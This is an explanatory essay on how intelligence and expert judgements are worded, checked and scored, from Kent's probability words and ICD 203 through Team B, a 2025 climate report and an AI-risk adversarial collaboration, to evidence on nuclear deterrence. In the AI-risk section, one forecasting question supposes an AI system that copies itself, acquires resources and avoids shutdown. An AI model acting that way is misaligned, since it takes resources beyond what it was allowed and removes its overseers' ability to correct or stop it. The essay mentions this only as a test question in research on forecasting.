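Unlike the Social Security trustees, who can count births and deaths, intelligence analysts have to judge what other governments are hiding, and sometimes predict decisions those governments have not yet made. Most of their reports are secret, so outsiders can rarely compare them with events. Much of the quality control in US intelligence consists of rules for how analysts word their uncertainty and explain their reasoning. There is less evidence on whether these rules make the judgements more accurate.

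### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the CIA board that had agreed to the wording. A few days later, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds.

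Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant by the sentence they had all approved, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The attack never came, so the lowest of these forecasts would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and the highest 0.64.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. They first tried 11 terms, but decided that intelligence data were too inexact for such fine distinctions. The second version had five:

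| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserved "possible" for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and ruled out modifiers such as "serious". Its table matching terms to numerical odds has gaps, so an analyst who thought the chance was 15% had no term for it.

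Some colleagues laughed at Kent's idea of an official vocabulary for probability. Others, whom he called the "poets", argued that he was giving language a bogus precision and that writers could convey only a general impression. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss distinctions that a careful writer worked hard to make. He gave up on an official vocabulary and tried to win over colleagues one at a time.

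A survey from the same year suggests both sides were partly right. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 analysts and 63 policy officials what percentages they attached to common phrases. For "probably", 90% of analysts gave an answer within 10 points of 75%, even though the word had no official definition. For "serious possibility", only 49% came within 10 points of the most common answer, and most answers ranged from 25% to 95%.

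Misread probability words can affect major decisions. In 1961 US military planners estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

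The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, tried expressing probabilities in numbers instead of words. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the trial mainly to pressure from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who disliked vague phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director a few months after the trial began, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, analysts could too.

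From January 1976, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) added a percentage to the judgements in some reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgements in one of its main report series and dropped the letters. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that.

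Marchio found no document explaining why the trial ended. It lost its strongest supporters when Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson left seven months later. Interviews with 97 users and producers of intelligence that year found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement.

Don Mathis, then a DIA analyst, gave two further reasons. Some analysts had too little training, and the agency did not consistently track whether its judgements turned out to be right. The lack of tracking was probably the more serious problem. A weather forecaster can compare a 70% chance of rain with the next day's weather, and improve. The DIA learned that some readers liked its percentages, but it could not tell whether the percentages were accurate.

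### The current US standard

Congress began requiring evaluations of analytic quality in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), first issued in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has amended since. It sets nine "tradecraft" standards, under which analysts should:

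1. Describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods.
2. Express and explain their uncertainty.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements.
4. Consider alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the reader.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones.
8. Make accurate judgements, without avoiding difficult ones.
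9. Use charts and other visuals where they help.

Agencies must review their reports against these standards. Reviewers can check most of the standards as soon as a report is finished, but they usually have to wait to check accuracy, and the directive does not require agencies to record how their forecasts turn out.

To express likelihood, analysts must choose from seven bands:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
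|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Unlike the IPCC's ranges, these do not overlap. But the same word can mean different things in different organisations. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the US bands with those of Britain's Defence Intelligence and found that they differed for every phrase. The upper limit for "likely", for example, was 80% in the United States and 70% in Britain.

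Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement, usually as high, moderate or low. ICD 203 forbids them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The 1951 sentence shows what difference the standard makes. Using Kent's own odds and some invented details about the evidence, an analyst today might write:

> Soviet-allied forces are likely (55–80%) to invade Yugoslavia before the end of 1951. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Several sources report military preparations, but we do not know whether Moscow has decided to attack. Large movements of fuel and ammunition to the border would raise our estimate.

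This version names an event and a deadline, so readers can later check whether the event happened in time. It would also have revealed the disagreement on Kent's board, because a member who thought the chance was 20% could not have approved the word "likely".

### Confidence levels without a definition

The rules for confidence have worked less well. *Time for a Change*, a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, reports that the 2007 directive never defined confidence levels. Most agencies had adopted the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria for assigning them. All gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many reports seemed to use "moderate" by default. The paper uses information only up to April 2019, so current practice may differ.

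The 2015 directive lists factors that confidence may depend on, such as the amount of evidence, but does not specify how much evidence is needed for a "high" rating. The paper found that the confusion continued. It suggests four options for the agencies: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept of confidence, replace it, or do nothing.

The paper also shows why stating probability and confidence in separate sentences does not solve the problem. In its hypothetical example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgement. The paper calls this combination nonsensical, because an analyst with poor evidence for an invasion should not have given it a probability above 95%.

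Analysts may not use the official likelihood scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a "tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. The former analyst thinks its seven bands are too many to be practical and proposes four. The "tiny percentage" is one person's recollection, and it is hard to interpret because the same article says analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the scale. Analysts may be using the scale's words without its definitions.

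### How accurate the forecasts are

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had included numerical probabilities in internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports. Experts from outside the analysts' unit judged the outcomes.

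The forecasts were very accurate. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Some of the questions were probably easy, such as whether either of two countries would start a war within six months. But the analysts also did well on the forecasts that experts rated as harder. When one event that happened and one that did not were picked at random from this group, the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 91% of the time, compared with 97% for the easier forecasts.

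Calibration was good too, and most of the error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points by reading 75% as 90%, and 90% as 100%. They derived and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. The correction also turns a 10% chance into zero, which would be dangerous if the event were a catastrophe.

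These results cover only part of what the analysts wrote. Mandel and Barnes did not score conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the 3,881 judgements, or explanations of past or current events, which made up 25%. They also excluded forecasts too vague to have a number or a clear outcome. Including these vague forecasts with neutral or partial scores made the average Brier score only slightly worse, at no more than about 0.1.

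The forecasts had short horizons, some up to six months and the rest six months to about a year. Accuracy did not differ between the two groups, but this is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade.

A much larger survey found the opposite bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When the officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time.

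The two results are less contradictory than they look. The survey measured quick, intuitive answers on a wide range of subjects, mostly about current facts. The Canadian analysts forecast events in their own regions, and their managers and other experts reviewed the drafts. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to sceptical readers makes analysts more cautious. If so, review may partly explain the good results, though neither study tested this directly.

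Studies of US intelligence have also reached mixed conclusions. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* tested a method for scoring forecasts expressed in words and found that those in ten unclassified reports were reasonably well calibrated.

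An agency needs to know whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it tries to correct them. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling everyone to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident. But Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies do not track their accuracy.

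### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Agencies also teach "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. The analyst makes a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

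Only negative ratings count towards the ranking. Suppose that four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A (2 each) and one strongly contradicts it (−2). Hypothesis B has three neutral ratings (0 each), plus one of 1 and one of −1. The method ranks B above A, because B's negative total is −1 and A's is −2.

The method also ignores how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence was considered. Dhami and colleagues (2019) note that its results can therefore depart from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. If one hypothesis starts at 10% and its only rival at 90%, and the single clue is twice as likely under the first, Bayes' theorem raises the first hypothesis to only 18%. But an analyst who marks the clue as inconsistent with the rival would rank the first hypothesis above it.

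In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported a test with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use the technique, and let the other half work however they liked. Each analyst estimated the chances that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and had 12 clues about the man, such as his language and age, along with the share of each tribe that fitted each clue.

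The technique did not help. Analysts who used it missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for those who did not. Random guesses would have missed by 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with the technique and 154% without it. Both differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

The technique made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the clues' actual value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But this did not make their probabilities more accurate, perhaps because the scoring rule combined the clues badly.

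This was one small experiment with fairly inexperienced analysts and an artificial problem, and real cases rarely come with exact percentages, so it is not strong evidence that the technique does harm. But agencies had been teaching the technique for years with very little evidence that it improved accuracy.

### Better forecasts and clearer reasoning

Two simple corrections did help in the same experiment. Dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their total, so that they added up to 100%, cut the average error from 23 points to 13. A similar correction followed by averaging the answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Averaging in groups of three gave much of the benefit. Some of this gain is arithmetic, because averaging random guesses also reduced the error, but only the averages of real analysts' answers got better at ranking the four tribes.

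Training can also help. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of instruction improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. In the survey of NATO officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

Stastny and Lehner found that a classified prediction market, which combined many analysts' forecasts, was more accurate than conventional reports on the same questions. Mandel (2019) is sceptical of this comparison, partly because the researchers had to infer probabilities from the reports' wording.

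ICD 203's rules on sources, assumptions and alternatives help a reviewer see what a judgement depends on, as does a completed grid of competing hypotheses. This can be valuable even if the first draft is no more accurate, because the reviewer can object to a weak source or a missing alternative. But a well-documented judgement can still be wrong, and an agency that grades only the documentation won't find out whether its judgements were right.

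### Numbers or words

Experiments only partly support the fear of false precision. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But people who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor forecasters. The later survey of NATO officials found about the same overconfidence with words as with numbers.

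Probability scales could reduce misunderstanding by using the meanings that people already give to the terms. Ho and colleagues built such scales, and these matched readers' interpretations more often than official scales did. In their climate test, part of the improvement came from wider ranges. "Very likely" started at 65% or 75% instead of 90%, which made it easier to understand correctly but less informative.

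Broad categories also discard information. When researchers rounded 764,448 forecasts of world events to coarser scales, the forecasts became less accurate, and the most skilled forecasters tended to lose the most accuracy. This is a reason to doubt the proposal for four bands. An analyst worried about seeming too precise can give a range, such as 10 to 15%, which is still clearer than "very unlikely".

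Numerical probabilities matter most for unlikely disasters. On the US scale, "very unlikely" covers both 5% and 20%, a fourfold difference in risk, and no term covers anything below 1%. A percentage can express a risk of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but even a long record without the event, as with nuclear war, would be little evidence of which figure was right.

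## Adversarial review in three attempts

A reviewer who shares an analyst's assumptions may check every source and still miss an error. Adversarial review is meant to catch such errors by giving the job to people who expect the conclusion to be wrong. Governments and researchers have tried it on Soviet nuclear strategy, climate science and the risk from AI, with very different results. The attempts differed in who chose the critics, whether both sides saw the same evidence, who judged the dispute, and whether anything could settle it.

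### Team B

In the 1970s the CIA and other US agencies produced regular National Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Critics had some grounds for thinking these were too reassuring, because in the 1960s the agencies had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that independent experts examine the same secret data and write a competing estimate. According to Fandom's *Team B*, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved the experiment in May 1976 over his top analysts' objections.

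Sixteen outsiders worked in three panels. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategy and aims. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, attracted nearly all the later controversy. It first met on 18 August (CIA, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*, 1976) and delivered its report in December.

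The instructions to Pipes's panel favoured one answer. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints them. The panel was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. Nobody asked it to look for a case that Soviet aims were less ambitious. The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals* reported that Pipes and Bush chose the members, and the panel's report acknowledged that they had deliberately picked people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat.

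The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It blamed the CIA's milder view on analysts who counted weapons, gave too little attention to Soviet military writings, and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

The two sides debated their findings that November, but no one had the job of deciding between them. The official estimate became more pessimistic anyway, describing a Soviet Union that sought superiority over the United States, where earlier estimates had described one that wanted parity. The Harvard Crimson attributed the change largely to the outsiders.

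The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, published in 1978, called outside review legitimate and found some of the criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. It also found that the panel on Soviet aims represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". The committee examined only the procedure and did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

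### What later evidence showed

Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. Pipes's panel expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Soviets had 235, according to Anne Cahn, a former arms-control official who studied the declassified reports. The panel on missiles argued that Soviet missiles might be more accurate than the official estimate suggested. In 1985 the CIA concluded that it had overrated the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the most important Soviet missiles.

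Pipes's panel made a more basic mistake about submarines. US intelligence knew that Soviet scientists were researching ways to detect submarines without using sound, but had found no working system. The panel found this absence hard to understand and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed a system unnoticed, though none has since come to light. If US intelligence had an even chance of missing such a system, finding nothing should have halved the odds that one existed, but the panel treated it as grounds for suspicion.

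Team B's defenders say that these details matter less than its account of Soviet thinking. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the historian Derek Leebaert, who accepts that the team made mistakes but says that Russian sources have since shown it to be "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". Interviews with former Soviet officials, which John Hines and colleagues published in 1995, partly support this view. The officials described war plans that relied on massive nuclear strikes, as Team B had said, but they also described political leaders who did not believe anyone could win a nuclear war.

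Both sides can therefore find support in the record, partly because Pipes's panel never specified what the Soviet Union would do if its aims were modest. A large arsenal is consistent with both a plan to win a war and a fear of losing one.

The defenders can also fairly say that the official estimates needed a challenge. But a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's assessments from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. The critics were right about the errors of the 1960s, but the estimates were already starting to run too high, and the exercise pushed them higher. Outsiders told to look for errors in either direction would have had a better chance of noticing this.

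### The Department of Energy's climate report

On 29 July 2025 the US government published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had assembled its five authors, according to the Department of Energy (2025). They were the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five had publicly disputed mainstream views on climate change. They wrote their first draft in about two months.

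They argued that warming from CO2 does less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They expected US climate policy to have what the Department of Energy called "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate. They also argued that many climate models warm too fast, and that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase.

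The EPA cited the report that same week in a proposal to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding." Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* describes this as the agency's finding that six greenhouse gases together endanger public health and welfare. US limits on vehicle emissions of these gases depended on it.

The Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) described the report as a draft and invited comments. On 2 September, when the comment period closed, more than 85 scientists led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp submitted a review of over 400 pages. They concluded that the report was biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy.

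Many of their objections concerned the selection of evidence. For example, the five authors had used the extreme heat of the 1930s to argue that US heatwaves have not become worse. The reviewers replied that the authors had misread the Dust Bowl, when drought and poor farming practices made the heat more severe. Zeke Hausfather complained that the authors had cast doubt on climate models using one figure from the supplement to his study of old projections, while ignoring the study's finding that most of the models had performed well.

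The five authors were right about some things. Mainstream climate scientists shared their complaints that the highest emissions scenario was implausible and that some models overestimate how fast the planet warms. But neither point shows that greenhouse gases are harmless.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine paid for their own study of the evidence behind the 2009 finding. The study covered many of the same topics as the Department of Energy's draft but did not review the draft line by line. In September 2025 it concluded that the finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, had already called the study partisan, so it was unlikely that both sides would accept its conclusions.

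### The lawsuit and the repeal

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how Wright had formed the group. A 1972 US law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to work in public, and this group had met in private. The Department of Energy disbanded it in early September, just after the comment period closed, so the five authors never gave the department a final version answering their critics.

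A federal district court found that the group had violated transparency laws, according to a later motion by states, cities and environmental organisations. According to the same motion, the EPA relied on the draft in its proposal but disclaimed it in the final rule and substituted a new analysis. The motion is quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) by Francis Menton, a lawyer who supports the repeal.

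The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, mainly arguing that Congress had not authorized it to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles. Opponents challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court. In mid-August the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. Earthjustice, one of the groups suing, adds in *Trump's EPA Rolled Back the 'Endangerment Finding.' We're Taking Them to Court* (2026) that the agency is now weakening the rules for power plants too.

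The scientists' criticism may have encouraged the EPA to stop relying on the report, but it did not save the finding. The legal decision ended up largely separate from the dispute over the evidence.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction, as well as a collapse that left either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

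*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute chose the participants. The 11 sceptics had put the risk of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

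Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and joined moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

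Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other group had written. The two groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

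### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that events would answer by 2030. For the most promising, each person estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if that were the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how far the answer would be expected to move that person's view.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

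| Question to be answered by 2030 | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do testers find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Do respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Does the median superforecaster put extinction risk at 5% or more? | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

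These are group medians, so the numbers in a row may come from different people. A "yes" on the first question would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. But the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so that outcome adds very little to the average.

Arithmetic limits how much any question could have been expected to change an estimate. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A group confident that the risk is tiny must also expect future evidence to leave its estimate roughly unchanged.

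The last two questions in the table were among the most informative for each group, but they have a different weakness. They ask whether people the group trusts will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the questions were informative mainly because such a change would be a sign of important new evidence. The answers wouldn't identify that evidence, though, and each group would be watching different people.

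Most adversarial collaborations seem to end without a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had completed one. About 34% of the answers were that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that no one had, and 41% that it was complicated. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because it leaves out opponents who fell out before finishing.

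### Keeping score on AI progress

The sceptics in the collaboration came from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views deserved more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

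Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

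A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The specialists did better, but still gave these results an average chance of only about 25%. The four misses are probably correlated as evidence against the superforecasters, because the same general improvement in language models raised all four scores.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. These accuracy scores don't show which group is right about 2100. A concerned specialist can point to the AI results, and a sceptical superforecaster can reply that predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting extinction.

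The institute has since set up a regular panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. For one question, respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among specialists and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

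The panel's views did change as AI improved. On a scale of technological impact where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, superforecasters raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. Specialists raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. New results brought the groups closer together without any debate, though the scale measures importance rather than danger.

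In October, panel member Benjamin Todd compared more of the forecasts with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd recalls predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI had reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his comparison is less systematic than the institute's own scoring. The panel did better on the economy, where most members correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on GDP or employment by then.

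### Criticism that leads to corrections

| | Team B | Climate report | AI risk collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the critics? | The CIA director and the panel's leader | The Energy Secretary | The institute, with help from its funder |
| Did both sides see the same evidence? | Yes, the same secret data | Yes, published research | Yes, though with different backgrounds |
| Who judged? | Nobody | Nobody whom both sides accepted | Nobody, though events will settle the short-term questions |
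| What could settle it? | Weapons counts, but not claims about aims | Data checks, but not the choice of policy | Very little before 2030 |

All three designs gave critics access to the same evidence, so that access does not explain why only some of the criticism was useful. Critics may not need to be neutral. Team B's members had strong views and still made some valid technical points. The outsiders who found the false collapse in Uzbekistan's economy did not need to be impartial, because anyone could rerun the analysis without that country.

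It matters more that someone else can check the objection. Evidence can show that "The Soviet Union will have 500 Backfires by 1984" is wrong, but almost nothing could refute "Soviet aims are more ambitious than they appear." Critics also need to be free to conclude that the original finding was right, or wrong in the other direction, and Team B's instructions did not allow this.

Someone must then have a duty to respond. IPCC authors have to answer every outside comment, but the Department of Energy's group disbanded before officially answering any. The Forecasting Research Institute handled a smaller error of its own better. Its panel had predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer among experts was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected that these are different quantities,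 and the institute corrected the wording, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

One careful reading of the question was enough to confirm that objection. No comparable check was available for the disagreement about catastrophe by 2100. The participants were willing, the procedure was fair and the organisers published every forecast, but the two sides still finished about 20 percentage points apart.

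## Judging claims about nuclear deterrence

Team B and the CIA argued over Soviet aims because US strategy relied on nuclear deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nuclear-armed governments claim that this threat has prevented nuclear war. Engineers can test much of the hardware behind the threat, but the claim is about what leaders would have done without the threat.

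### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The table updates the earlier calculation to 81 years and adds a yearly risk of 3%. It assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Probability of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |

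The record is fairly good evidence against a risk as high as 3% a year, but much weaker evidence against 1%. Someone who began by thinking the three risks equally likely should now give the lowest a 64% chance of being right, but should still expect a 31% chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years. The record may also make the past look safer than it was, because some of the wars that could have happened would have left nobody to study it.

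Even if we knew that the yearly risk of nuclear war was 0.1%, it could be that low because deterrence works well or because nuclear-armed states have seldom wanted to attack each other. Deterrence may also reduce one danger while increasing another. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists seven kinds of paths to nuclear war, including accidents, unauthorised launches and decisions based on false information. Keeping weapons ready to fire may discourage a deliberate attack but makes some of those other paths more likely.

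### Archives and the Cuban missile crisis

Historians look for evidence of deterrence in particular crises and check their accounts against documents and the memories of people on both sides. They long had to rely mainly on American sources for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In the usual version, President Kennedy's firmness and larger arsenal forced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

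As the Cold War ended, former officials began to talk and Soviet archives partly opened, revealing that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba during the missile crisis, roughly four times the American estimate. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned only in 1992 that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Former US officials confirmed that Kennedy's brother had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A Soviet submarine that the US Navy was forcing to the surface had a nuclear torpedo aboard, and accounts differ over how close its captain came to firing it.

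These discoveries showed that Khrushchev had won a concession and that an invasion would have been much more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers realised. But people still disagree about what the crisis shows about deterrence. Both leaders stepped back partly because they feared nuclear war, which supports the theory, yet nuclear weapons had also caused the crisis. *Deterrence* (Lebow and Stein, 1990) points out that one Soviet aim in sending the missiles was to deter an American invasion. This partly worked, since Kennedy promised not to invade.

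### How to count a success

Political scientists have tried to look beyond single crises by comparing many of them. Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) examined 54 attempts between 1900 and 1980 to protect another state by threatening its potential attacker. Success was associated with stronger local forces and with close political and economic ties between the defender and the state it protected, but not systematically with a formal alliance. Many of the cases predate nuclear weapons, so the study tested deterrence in general.

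Lebow and Stein went through the same history and got very different results. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, compares the two counts:

| | Attempts at deterrence | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Huth and Russett's later list | 58 | 34 |
| Lebow and Stein | 10 | 2 at most |

Both teams used the same definition of deterrence but disagreed about how to tell whether a state had meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein objected that states move troops for many reasons, and wanted documents and other historical evidence of intent. Huth and Russett replied that their critics had no fixed rules for weighing such evidence, so knowing how a crisis ended could influence how they classified it. Both objections are reasonable. Researchers disagree even about famous cases. Huth and Russett counted the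 Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while an earlier study had counted it as a failure.

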